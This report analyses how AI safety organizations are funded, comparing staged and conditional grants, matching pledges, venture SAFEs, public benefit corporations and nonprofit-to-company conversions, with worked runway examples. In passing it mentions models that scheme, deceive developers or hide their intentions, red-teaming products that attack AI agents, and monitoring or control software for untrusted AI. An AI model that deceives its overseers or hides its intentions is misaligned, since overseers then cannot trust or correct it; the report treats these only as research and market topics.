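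Some funders promise nothing beyond the first grant. When it ends, they decide from scratch whether to make another and how large it should be. Coefficient Giving does this by default, and NIH does it at the end of a four- or five-year project. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) reports that NIH investigators usually start reapplying about a year early, partly to leave time to revise and resubmit a rejected application. A founder with a nine-month pre-seed grant can't start a year early. But a fresh decision can also provide far more money than an earlier agreement would have. Epoch AI's three-year, $68 million renewal is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years.

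A matching pledge leaves the decision to other donors. The funder pays only if they do.

When founders calculate their runway, they can count scheduled instalments in full. They should count a conditional instalment only if they would still have time to change their plans after missing the condition. They should not count a renewal they hope to get, or a matching pledge until the other donor's money has arrived.

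### What Resolution's condition rewards

Resolution planned at launch to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It wanted $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if it could show that many lines of research were succeeding in parallel. The $108 million base is within that first range, and the full grant is slightly above the range.

The base would pay nearly four years of salaries at the largest planned size of 80 people, not counting benefits or compute. At Resolution's level 4 salary of $346,000, those salaries would cost $27.7 million a year. The conditional money probably pays for faster growth. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automated research, which uses a lot of AI tokens. If all 80 people used $600 of AI models per working day, the median in OpenAI's research organization, the bill would be around $12 million a year.

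Tying the extra money to hiring makes sense because Resolution can't use it well without people to direct the work. Resolution describes its research as bets that could all fail, and would consider it useful to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. If the $52 million depended instead on a working alignment method, Resolution would have a financial reason to play down those obstacles.

The condition has weaknesses too. Resolution admits that the field is short of experienced researchers and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. It can't easily fill places with junior researchers, because it doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. The obvious way to meet a headcount target would be to lower its standards. The announcement gives no number of hires or deadline and doesn't specify who decides. Coefficient may have left this vague on purpose, since judgment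 is harder to game than a number, but the vagueness also makes planning harder.

Compute needs differ from milestones as a condition for funding, because needing more compute is not an achievement. If automated research proves less useful than Resolution hopes, Resolution will need fewer tokens, and Coefficient can spend the money elsewhere. But a team that wants the money can easily use more tokens.

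Holding back a third may also have helped Coefficient move quickly. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, for an organization with no track record of its own.

The same proportions would put a small team at serious risk of running out of money. With a $600,000 grant and a 67.5 percent base, the three-person team in the earlier example would receive $405,000 at first. After its sponsor's 6 percent fee, that would cover 8.1 months of spending at $47,000 a month. Three months of hiring and five months of waiting for a renewal would use up almost all of it.

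### Why funders hold money back

Venture capital investors have paid in stages for decades. An entrepreneur usually knows more than the investor about how a project is going, and may want to continue after an outsider would have given up. When payments are staged, the investor reviews the project before each one and can stop funding it. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested this idea on a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors checked more often on firms in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and high valuations relative to their assets.

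An AI safety group has almost no tangible assets and spends nearly everything on research, so by this logic its funders should check on it often. But venture investors have a fairly definite test, and stop funding firms that have little chance of going public. A safety funder has no similar test, so it learns less from each check.

Even venture investors pay most of the money up front. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined 213 investment rounds in 119 companies between 1987 and 1999. Investors held back part of the promised money in just under 15 percent of all rounds and about 20 percent of first rounds. In two cases they paid only 5 percent at closing. The median commitment was $4.5 million, and the median amount paid immediately was $3.6 million.

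When investors held money back, they most often tied it to actions, such as hiring a chief executive or completing a new business plan. These conditions appeared in about 9 percent of rounds, compared with about 4 percent for conditions tied to financial results and 3 percent for those tied to other results, such as a patent or a finished clinical test. Resolution's hiring condition therefore resembles the most common kind in venture capital. Contract conditions typically had time limits of 12 to 18 months, about as long as an entire pre-seed grant from Project Tailwind.

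### When a checkpoint is worth having

A simple calculation shows when paying in stages helps a funder. Suppose a project needs 0.3 units of money to begin and another 0.7 to finish. It has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case it is worth 3 units once finished. A bad project is worth nothing.

If the funder pays everything at once, the expected value is 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.20. If it pays 0.3 first and a perfect checkpoint then identifies the good projects, it spends the remaining 0.7 only on those. The expected value is then 0.4 × (3 − 0.7) − 0.3 = 0.62, about three times as much.

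Real checkpoints make mistakes. Suppose this one still stops every bad project but also stops half the good ones. The value of staging falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 2.3 − 0.3 = 0.16, less than the 0.20 from paying everything at once. If *s* is the share of good projects that pass the checkpoint, staging is better when 0.92*s* − 0.3 > 0.20, that is, when *s* is above about 54 percent.

This assumes that the checkpoint always stops bad projects, which is generous. If it lets through a share *f* of them, each one wastes another 0.7 units:

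Value of staging = 0.92*s* − 0.42*f* − 0.3

If a quarter of bad projects pass the checkpoint, about 66 percent of good ones have to pass for instalments to work better than paying the whole grant at once. If half of bad projects pass, 77 percent of good ones have to.

| Arrangement | Good projects that continue | Bad projects that continue | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything at once | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
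| Perfect checkpoint | 100% | 0% | 0.62 |
| Strict checkpoint | 50% | 0% | 0.16 |
| Fairly good checkpoint | 80% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | −0.05 |

The result also depends on how likely the funder thinks the project is to be good at the start. If the chance is 60 percent, paying at once is worth 0.80, and a checkpoint that stops every bad project has to pass about 80 percent of good ones to do better. If the chance is only 30 percent, paying at once loses 0.10, so a sensible funder would refuse. A staged grant is still worth making if the checkpoint passes more than about 43 percent of good projects. Unknown founders are often in this position, and without a staged grant they would get no grant.

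A first instalment also has to last long enough for the team to produce work worth judging. For the $600,000 team, 0.3 units is $180,000. After the sponsor's fee, that lasts 3.6 months at full spending, or 5.3 months if the two colleagues start in the fourth month. In the second case, the full team would have just over two months together, and the funder would need some of that time to make its decision, so the checkpoint would mostly test how quickly the founder can recruit.

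### The cost of checking

Every checkpoint costs the grantee and the funder money, often much more through delay than through paperwork. If a review took 20 hours, about what founders usually spend on Coefficient Giving's initial investigations, it would use about $1,600 of a founder's time at a salary of $130,000 plus on-costs. If the team can't start the next stage until the funder decides, one idle month costs $47,000, or 0.078 units. In the basic example, that delay raises the share of good projects that the funder must recognize at the checkpoint from 54 to 63 percent.

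Checkpoints take staff time, which is already Coefficient Giving's main constraint. If it gave every new grantee a checkpoint halfway through, its grantmakers would have to make a second decision about each one and would have less time for new applicants. It can save some of that time by routinely approving grantees who are clearly doing well and closely reviewing only the doubtful ones.

### How well checkpoints work in practice

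The best evidence on stopping projects partway comes from ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research. Its staff review milestones and work plans every quarter, ExecutiveGov reports. They can quickly end a project that fails to progress, according to *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data and found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with a shortened timeline or reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects that ended up a similar size. This suggests that staff mostly cut weaker projects. But the cuts may also have disrupted good projects, and nobody can observe what a cancelled project would have found. This makes it very hard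 to measure the share of good projects that a checkpoint recognizes, and no AI safety funder appears to have published an estimate.

ARPA-E's programme directors can also rewrite a milestone. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* lists this, along with changing budgets and timelines, as part of the agency's active management. It probably saves some good projects, since a team that makes an unexpected discovery can agree on a new target with its programme director instead of failing the old one. But the programme director needs the time and expertise to follow the work, which an overstretched grantmaker may not have.

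Theory gives another reason to expect mistakes. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) models a project that moves unevenly towards a target, and faster when the worker puts in more effort. The funder can't see that effort, so it can't tell whether slow progress comes from laziness or bad luck. The best contract ends the project at a fixed cutoff, sooner than if the funder could see the effort, and sets a less ambitious target. In this model, the cutoff keeps people working hard but also stops some good projects. A safety nonprofit whose founders gave up laboratory salaries may have less need of that threat, although the cutoff could still stop their project.

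### Conditions and how they fail

Conditions on payment can measure four main things, and each has its own weaknesses.

| What the condition measures | Example | How a team can game it | How a good team can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hire four researchers by month nine | Hire weaker candidates | The best candidate accepts a laboratory's offer |
| Outputs | Finish two papers | Split one result into two | The main experiment gives a negative result |
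| Outcomes | Persuade a laboratory to adopt a safety method | Count a token trial as adoption | The laboratory changes its priorities |
| Outside money | Raise $200,000 from other donors | Count a gift that would have come anyway | A donor pays a week after the deadline |

Safety funders care most about outcomes, but these come late and depend on many other people. The National Academies review cites research showing that measures of innovation are inherently noisy, so decisions about innovation should respond less sharply to performance. Agencies therefore often look at intermediate results. The review also notes that short-term rewards suit steady improvements to a known technology, while exploring something new requires more time and tolerance of failure.

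Tying payment to intermediate results encourages gaming because a team tends to work hardest on whatever the contract rewards. Kaplan and Stromberg describe the standard answer in economic theory, which is to make pay depend less on measured results and more on judgment. A research funder might therefore read the work and talk to the team instead of counting papers.

Some outputs are much easier to check than others. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) now funds teams to build critical software with security properties that a computer can prove. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each finished system to look for flaws. Such short cycles are possible because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, whereas a theory of how models learn to deceive can't be confirmed or refuted in eight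 weeks.

AI progress creates another problem for output conditions. A target set in January, such as automating some research task, may be easy by December because someone else released a better model, so a team could pass its milestone by waiting. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for proposals for an earlier stage of the same programme, tried to deal with this by asking applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed and to predict how their own metrics would change, allowing for general improvements in AI. Safety funders could usefully copy this.

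Li's model shows why it is risky to tie money to what researchers report. A funder pays a scientist to work on a project that may not be viable, and the scientist may notice a promising sign that nobody else can interpret. The scientist keeps quiet because a funder who knew that success was now more likely could offer a smaller bonus for it. The funder can prevent this only by paying as much for a report as the scientist would earn by hiding the finding, and then the reports no longer save it money.

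The best contract in the model uses no reports and sets a schedule of bonuses for success in advance. The bonuses rise during a research stage, then drop to a low, constant level. A scientist who has found nothing promising stops when the bonus drops, while one who has found something carries on. Li's result holds even if the scientist can prove the finding, because the scientist can still hide it.

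The founders of a safety nonprofit are paid salaries, not bonuses for success, so their incentives differ from those of the scientist in Li's model. They are more likely to exaggerate good news than to hide it, because good news brings renewal. The difference matters most for bad news. Under some conditions in the model, the scientist has no reason to hide it, but a founder who reports a dead end may lose their job. Payment on fixed dates protects an honest founder from that, at least until the grant ends.

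For a first grant, a few input conditions and a conversation about the work are probably the best a funder can do. A founder can also ask for a condition with an alternative. For example, the funder could release the second instalment if the team either finishes a working method or writes a clear account of why the method failed.

### When the funder changes its mind

A team can meet all its funder's requirements and still lose the money because the funder no longer wants the work. In 2025 ARIA planned to give a single nonprofit £18 million for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. New founding teams could apply. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, then opened the main competition on June 25 with a deadline of October 1.

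ARIA expected applications to the competition to run to 30 to 50 pages and answer 14 technical and organizational questions. Applicants needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and ARIA preferred to see letters from prospective staff who had agreed to join if the project was funded. The winner would have reported against technical milestones that it had proposed and then agreed with ARIA.

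ARIA never made the award. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025) explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had expected, and that many of the capabilities the new organization would have developed now seemed likely to appear anyway. Dalrymple thought the competition would probably end without a winner, and he quickly agreed when the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately.

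The decision made sense on ARIA's assumptions, because success had become less valuable and the remaining money was better spent elsewhere. But much of the harm fell on the applicants, because they lost the outside funders and prospective staff who had promised to join only if ARIA paid. Any checkpoint lets a funder react to news unrelated to the grantee, and there will be a lot of such news in a field that changes this fast.

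Founders can reasonably ask for an agreement that lets the funder stop funding for its own reasons but requires it to pay for an orderly closure. For the three-person team, the $81,250 for notice and severance is about 14 percent of the grant, a modest expense for a funder that wants the freedom to change its strategy.

Governments still favor this approach. The US NSF, for example, has announced $1.5 billion over ten years in milestone-based funding for its X-Labs, which are new independent research organizations.

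### Matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in its 2025 round and lists 29 of them, worth $8.83 million. Another $0.88 million, which it had already awarded as Speculation Grants, also carried matching conditions, bringing the total to the $9.71 million counted earlier.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that an applicant chooses a matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar, and one of four deadlines. It also says how much it wants as an ordinary grant before matching begins. To decide how far to favour applicants who accept matching, SFF's algorithm calculates what each would receive without it, then estimates how much extra good the outside donations would do, allowing for the share of the pledge that the applicant will probably collect. The ratio between the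 two values becomes a multiplier on the evaluators' ratings.

Twenty-two of the 29 recipients chose a dollar-for-dollar match. Four chose the lowest rate, 25 cents for each dollar raised from other donors: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Effective Institutions Project, FAR AI and Lightcone Infrastructure. To collect every pledge, the 29 organizations would have to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. These four hold about a quarter of the pledged money but would have to raise $9.1 million, or 59 percent, of that total. The most demanding terms are mostly used by organizations that already have donors.

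Recipients claim the money after each quarter by sending copies of their donation acknowledgements. They can collect part of a pledge, but only in quarters when at least $10,000 of matching money is due. At the lowest matching rate, reaching that minimum requires $40,000 of donations in one quarter. The pledge is not legally binding, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes it as a strong intention to pay.

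The program is easy to game, mostly because SFF will match a gift that a donor had already promised, as long as the money arrives after SFF announces the pledge and before the deadline. The gift doesn't have to mention the match, and one foundation grant can unlock the whole pledge. An organization that expects a large grant in the spring can therefore collect matching money without persuading anyone to give more. SFF excludes money that comes directly or indirectly from its own funder, but its algorithm can't determine how many of the other donations are new.

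A matching pledge can leave a small team short of money if its other fundraising fails. Suppose the example team wins $300,000, half of it as a dollar-for-dollar pledge. If it raises $150,000 elsewhere, it has $450,000 and can operate for nine months after its sponsor's fee. If it raises nothing, it has $150,000 and can operate for three months. SFF deducts any earlier Speculation Grant from the guaranteed part first, so if the team has already spent a $40,000 Speculation Grant, only $110,000 in new cash is certain, which lasts about 2.2 months.

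New founders should be cautious about trading a guaranteed grant for a larger matching pledge. They can ask for an ordinary grant big enough to cover the months before the first donations are likely to arrive, and seek matching only above that amount. A pledge may still help, since it gives hesitant donors a reason to give and a deadline.

### Asking for more within three months

Project Tailwind's founders can apply for more money before their first grant ends, and Coefficient Giving suggests that a pre-seed team with a promising idea might seek seed money within three months. Good progress can therefore lead to more funding early, whereas ARPA-E's staff reacted mainly to poor performance. A Tailwind team that makes slow progress still has the rest of its first grant to spend.

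Applying early also gives founders time to apply again if they are refused. Suppose the example team's founder applies for seed money at the end of month three, two new colleagues start in month four, and the decision and payment take five months. By the end of month eight, the team has spent about $295,000 and has $269,000 left. If Coefficient says no, the team can operate for another 5.7 months, just long enough for one more five-month application.

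However, three months is very little time to show that an idea works. In the example, the founder would be applying before either colleague had started. The offer therefore suits founders who can test ideas themselves, perhaps with AI agents, much better than founders who first have to hire. It also suits ideas that show early signs of success. The invitation doesn't help a founder with a slower idea, but it doesn't hurt them either, unless Coefficient comes to expect good teams to apply early.

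The smallest seed grant is more than three times the size of the example team's grant, so a team that only needs another year for the same three people may be better off asking for a second grant of roughly the same size. Tailwind's offer covers renewals as well as expansions, and it doesn't require a team to grow.

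## Venture seed rounds compared with philanthropic grants

A company can raise its first money by selling part of itself, but a nonprofit can't because nobody owns it. Investors usually invest in rounds. Money from the first, a pre-seed or seed round, normally has to last until the company can raise a larger round, called a Series A, within about two years. The investors profit mainly by selling their shares later at a much higher price, so they look for companies that could become very large.

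### SAFEs, caps and dilution

In a priced round, founders and investors agree on the company's value, and the investors receive shares immediately. These are usually preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before the founders do if the company closes or sells cheaply. The lead investor often takes a seat on the board and can veto some decisions, such as selling the company.

Very young companies mostly use SAFEs instead. The investor pays now and receives shares when the company holds a priced round. Carolynn Levy of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator created the contract in 2013, according to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*. A standard SAFE has no interest, repayment date, votes or board seat, so the founders keep control until the priced round.

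Usually the only term to negotiate in a SAFE is the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the money can convert into shares. If the cap is $10 million and the next round values the company at $40 million, the SAFE converts as if the company were worth $10 million, so its holder gets about four times as many shares per dollar as the new investors. If the next round values the company at $6 million, the SAFE converts at that lower value.

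The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), run by Y Combinator's former president Geoff Ralston, invests $100,000 with a $10 million cap. Two directories, Granted and Superscout's *SAIF*, describe the cap as post-money. A post-money cap includes all the money raised on SAFEs, so SAIF's stake is its investment divided by the cap, or 1 percent.

Y Combinator's original SAFE had a pre-money cap, which excluded the money raised on SAFEs. If a company raised $2 million on SAFEs with a $10 million pre-money cap, SAIF's $100,000 would buy 0.83 percent ($100,000 ÷ $12 million). With a $10 million post-money cap, SAIF still gets 1 percent, the SAFE investors together get 20 percent instead of 16.7, and the founders give up the difference. More than 80 percent of SAFEs are now post-money, according to *SAFE dominates early stage* (2025), a post on a forum run by Carta, which keeps share records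 for start-ups.

SAIF's 1 percent stake shrinks when the company sells more shares. In an example from Y Combinator's *Post-Money Safe User Guide*, a company sells 15 percent of itself through SAFEs, grants options to staff and then raises a Series A. The SAFE holders end up with 9.09 percent and the original owners with about 47 percent, so the founders no longer hold a majority.

If later rounds halve SAIF's stake to 0.5 percent, the company would have to be worth $200 million for SAIF's shares to be worth ten times what it paid. Most start-ups never reach that value, so venture funds need a few very large successes to pay for the failures. A ten-person testing firm with steady contracts and no plan to expand could do a lot for AI safety and still be a poor investment on these terms.

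### The same sum as a grant and as an investment

The three-person team from the runway example had a $600,000 grant and a fiscal sponsor. The table compares that grant with $600,000 raised on SAIF's terms.

| | Grant through a sponsor | SAFE with a $10m post-money cap |
|---|---|---|
| Money the team can spend | $564,000 | $600,000 |
| Runway at $47,000 a month | 12.0 months | 12.8 months |
| Price to the founders | No shares | 6 percent of the company |
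| Permitted uses | A stated project, or any charitable work | Any business of the company |
| Money left at the end of the period | Often goes back to the funder | Stays in the company |
| Next source of money | A renewal or another funder | A larger round, or customers |
| If the team closes | It writes up its results and returns what is left | Investors get what is left before the founders do |

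The extra 0.8 months is mostly an illusion. The sponsor's fee paid for payroll and accounting, which the company has to buy for itself.

The permitted uses of the money matter more. A company whose method fails in month four can change direction without asking anyone, much like a nonprofit with general operating support, but the company's new direction has to lead to something people will buy. Showing why a promising safety method can't work gives a grant-funded team a useful paper, but it leaves a company with nothing to sell and about eight months of cash.

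SAIF's actual $100,000 would last a founder working alone about five months, and the full team about two. It is less than Project Tailwind's smallest pre-seed grant, and SAIF doesn't expect it to last long. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promises weekly office hours to help founders find customers and raise seed capital. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that Ralston also coaches them on applying to Y Combinator. The money supports founders while they raise more, so those who want to spend those months on research would be better off with a small grant.

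### First rounds of safety companies

Goodfire studies how neural networks work internally, a field called interpretability, and sells tools based on that research. It raised a $7 million seed round in August 2024, according to Founder Lodge's *Goodfire*. Eight months later it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing the three rounds to $207 million in 18 months.

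Irregular, which tests frontier models for dangerous hacking abilities and builds defences, raised its first announced funding much later in its life. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that it already had contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced $80 million in September 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), which advised Irregular, describes the $80 million as seed and Series A funding together, so it is a poor guide to the size of a seed round. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) reports a valuation of $450 million.

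Gray Swan came out of a research group at Carnegie Mellon University and sells testing and protection for AI systems. Tool Directory's *Gray Swan AI*, an entry in a software directory, lists its seed round at about $5.5 million and is the only source for that figure. In May 2026 the company raised a $40 million Series A.

Seldon Lab, an accelerator for AI security companies, supported Andon Labs, Lucid Computing, Workshop Labs and others in its first group. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Seldon reports that these teams together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with AI labs including Anthropic and xAI. Seldon takes direct credit for at least $565,000 of the investment, about a twentieth of the total, and for making Workshop Labs' round succeed. The teams might have raised much of the rest without Seldon.

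| Company | First announced round | Next round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $7m, August 2024 | $50m, April 2025 | 8 months |
| Irregular | $80m, September 2025 | None listed by September 2026 | – |
| Gray Swan | About $5.5m, date not stated | $40m, May 2026 | Not known |
| Apollo Research | Amount not disclosed, January 2026 | None announced | – |

Other security start-ups raised similar amounts. Trent AI, which looks for security flaws in AI agents and the code they write, launched with $13 million in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding*, 2026). Dam Secure, which checks AI-generated code, raised a $4 million seed round (Paladin Capital Group, *Dam Secure Raises $4M to Secure AI-Generated Code for Enterprises*). RunSybil, whose agents hack companies' software to find weaknesses, raised $40 million in March 2026 (Goldman, *AI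 cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*, 2026). By these standards, Goodfire's seed round was ordinary, but its later rounds were unusual.

These examples give a range but not a median. The sample is also small. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts only nine AI safety deals for the part of 2026 it covers, four of them seed rounds. Companies tend to announce large rounds more often than small or failed ones, so founders can expect to raise less than the announcements suggest.

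### Is venture money larger?

Venture seed rounds are mostly no larger than the philanthropic seed grants available to founders whom Coefficient Giving wants to fund. The seed rounds of Goodfire, Gray Swan, Trent AI and Dam Secure all fall within Tailwind's range for seed grants. At the later stage, Resolution's $160 million grant was slightly larger than Goodfire's $150 million round, and Resolution's founders gave up no shares for it.

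The clearer advantage of venture money is that more people can provide it. Apollo Research, an evaluator that used to be a nonprofit project, names ten investors in its seed round and says investors wanted to put in more than it accepted. Goodfire names nine in its latest round. A nonprofit with a comparable budget would depend mostly on Coefficient Giving. If one venture firm refuses, the founders can try dozens of others, most of which don't get their money from Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn.

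Very small first sums are harder to compare. Catalyze Impact requires members of its investor network to be able to invest at least $20,000 a year, slightly more than it requires of its donors. The start-ups these investors meet have typically never raised investment before. An unknown team would probably raise similar amounts from investors and donors.

Founders also hope that sales will eventually replace fundraising. Irregular reported "millions in annual revenue" in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, when it announced its $80 million. The directory Startupim lists it with 125 staff a year later. At $200,000 a person, as in the three-person example, that staff would cost $25 million a year, and revenue of a few million would cover only a fraction of this. Without any sales, the $80 million would last a little over three years. Irregular's revenue may well have grown since, but even a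 safety company with some of the best customers in the industry needed investors to pay for most of its expansion.

### Which safety work earns revenue

Customers pay for safety work such as testing, monitoring and security when an AI failure would soon cost them money or embarrass them. Gray Swan has more than 20 customers among laboratories and large companies, according to Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. One of its products attacks a client's AI agents to find weaknesses before release, and another watches agents in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research sells Watcher, which monitors coding agents.

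Some basic research can also attract paying partners. Goodfire's include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes using interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations (statements it invents) and to find a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. Only part of this is safety work, but the same tools might one day reveal a model that deceives its developers.

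Other work has no obvious buyer. More Light, from Catalyze Impact's 2024–25 programme, protects whistleblowers at AI companies, and those companies won't pay for that. Advice to governments on regulating AI has no obvious customer either. Evaluators can sell their tests, but this makes them somewhat less independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all use Gray Swan, and their published safety reports cite its results. There is no public sign that this has softened Gray Swan's findings, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

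The founders in the Catalyze programme mostly chose a legal form that matched their likely buyers. Catalyze Impact lists at least three of the eleven organizations as companies: TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware, the brain-emulation group Netholabs, and an unnamed start-up building software to automate safety research. Other founders could copy the way TamperSec split its plans. It wanted up to $1.5 million of investment for engineering, and another $500,000 for a system that would let outsiders check hardware security assessments without learning how to attack the hardware. That system would benefit everyone who relies on the checks, so it suits a donor much better than an investor.

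Customer demand can also be a reason for donors not to fund a product. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI safety products* asked whether the capabilities team of an AI company that cared only about profit would build the same product anyway. If so, a donor who pays for it adds little, and a tool that makes AI agents more reliable may mainly make them more profitable. The same reader saw a benefit in monitoring products, which could collect realistic examples of misbehaviour on a scale that researchers can't match, although the examples might contain customers' private code.

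A good test for a founder choosing between a grant and venture investment is whether large AI companies would build the product themselves within a year. If they would, neither a grant nor an investment in a small competitor looks wise.

### Public benefit corporations

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is meant to let a company take investors' money without having to put their profits first. Most American PBCs that raise venture capital register in Delaware, where directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. A director who delays a profitable product because it is unsafe can therefore defend that decision more easily than a director of an ordinary company.

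The protection is limited because only shareholders, not customers, donors or the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need at least 2 percent of the shares. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also remove the public benefit from the charter. Founders who sell most of their company may therefore be unable to preserve its mission.

Coefficient Giving is open to funding a company if its work demonstrates a charitable purpose and a PBC structure would make it more effective, but it doesn't expect to fund other companies. It warns that such grants add some complexity and time. With the founders' consent, it can also pass good proposals to investors who care about safety. A founder who registers an ordinary company because it is quick may later have to change its form to qualify, as TamperSec expected to do.

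Some founders add stronger protections. Apollo Research has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The board now has three seats, so the other two directors can outvote him. If it grew to six seats, the two mission directors would still need two more votes for a majority.

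Luthien, which makes software for controlling untrusted AI, relies more on its founders to protect its mission. They hold shares with seven times the normal voting rights, so they keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one-eighth of the shares. Luthien's charter also allows an outside body to appoint a mission director, but the founders have put off the appointment and set no deadline. This arrangement protects the mission from investors but not from founders who change their minds.

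Bad terms in a first round can undo much of this. Seldon Lab says it blocked a "predatory investor" who might have had a 40 percent chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. Seldon doesn't explain the figure, so the number is best treated as a guess. But new founders without a lawyer or an experienced adviser could easily sign away a veto they later need.

### Nonprofits that became companies

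Several safety organizations have started on grants and later moved to investment. Apollo Research began in 2023 as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor and announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) gives three reasons: demand for its tests is growing and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it, it needs to operate at a much larger scale, and it believes frontier AI safety will become a large market that it can help shape. 50Y led its seed round, and SAIF and Macroscopic also took part.

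A charity's assets have to stay in charitable use, so founders can't give its software to a company they own. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property the new company wanted, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo had told its philanthropic funders since 2023 that it might become a company. The nonprofit's remaining money will go to work that fits its original purpose, such as research on how models scheme, though Apollo had not settled the details in January. Philanthropy will continue to pay for some of Apollo's research and its governance work.

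Luthien became a company earlier in its life and for more immediate reasons. It was still waiting for the IRS to approve its charitable status when it won a place in Seldon Lab's second group, which ran from January to April 2026. Seldon accepts only companies. Luthien also complained that grant cycles move more slowly than the market for coding agents. It discussed the remaining grant money with each donor separately. Its founders had assigned their inventions directly to the new company, so it avoided the valuation that Apollo needed.

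The best-known case is OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit and then created a company to raise money. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional for-profit structure. The company did so in October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation after an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit still controls the company, according to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), and holds shares worth about $130 billion. It has committed $25 billion of this to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

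A team raising a few million dollars won't face terms on that scale, but the case shows how an organization that relies on investors for its next round can end up changing its structure to suit them. Founders who might convert should tell their first donors, as Apollo did, and record which money paid for which code.

Donor money can also go into companies as an investment. Seldon Lab raised part of its funding through a SAFE on Manifund, and any returns go back to the donor's balance on the platform. Unlike a grant, such an investment can return money for the donor to give away again, but only if the company succeeds commercially. Seldon also received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund without giving up any shares.

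### Do customers change the research?

Critics of venture funding worry that growth targets pull a company toward whatever sells. Gray Swan's announcement is consistent with this, since the first use it lists for its $40 million is expanding sales and marketing. Irregular says its work is "not about governance or theory" but about practical tools. Seldon Lab says that one of the most likely ways its programme could fail is that companies drift away from safety-critical problems despite its guidance.

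None of this shows that either company gave up research it would otherwise have done. Both started in security, where their customers' problems are close to their own interests. Customer demand is more likely to affect which dangers they study. Businesses pay to stop attackers from hijacking an AI agent or stealing data through it because these attacks already happen, but few would pay to test whether a much more capable future model could hide its intentions for months.

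Goodfire's record is more encouraging. It has kept a programme of basic research, and in September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model back to individual training examples. Such research also attracted OpenAI, which considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Sam Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Investors will sometimes pay for exploratory research, but Goodfire had $207 million to spend on it. A company with only a $7 million seed round has less room for work that may not pay off.

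*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. Its investors didn't force a quick sale, even though the price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation nine months earlier. It is unclear whether "valuable" meant to the world or to shareholders. Had Goodfire accepted, only one laboratory might have had access to its best tools.

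The assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026, in which outside groups examine its models from inside the company, offer the clearest comparison. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

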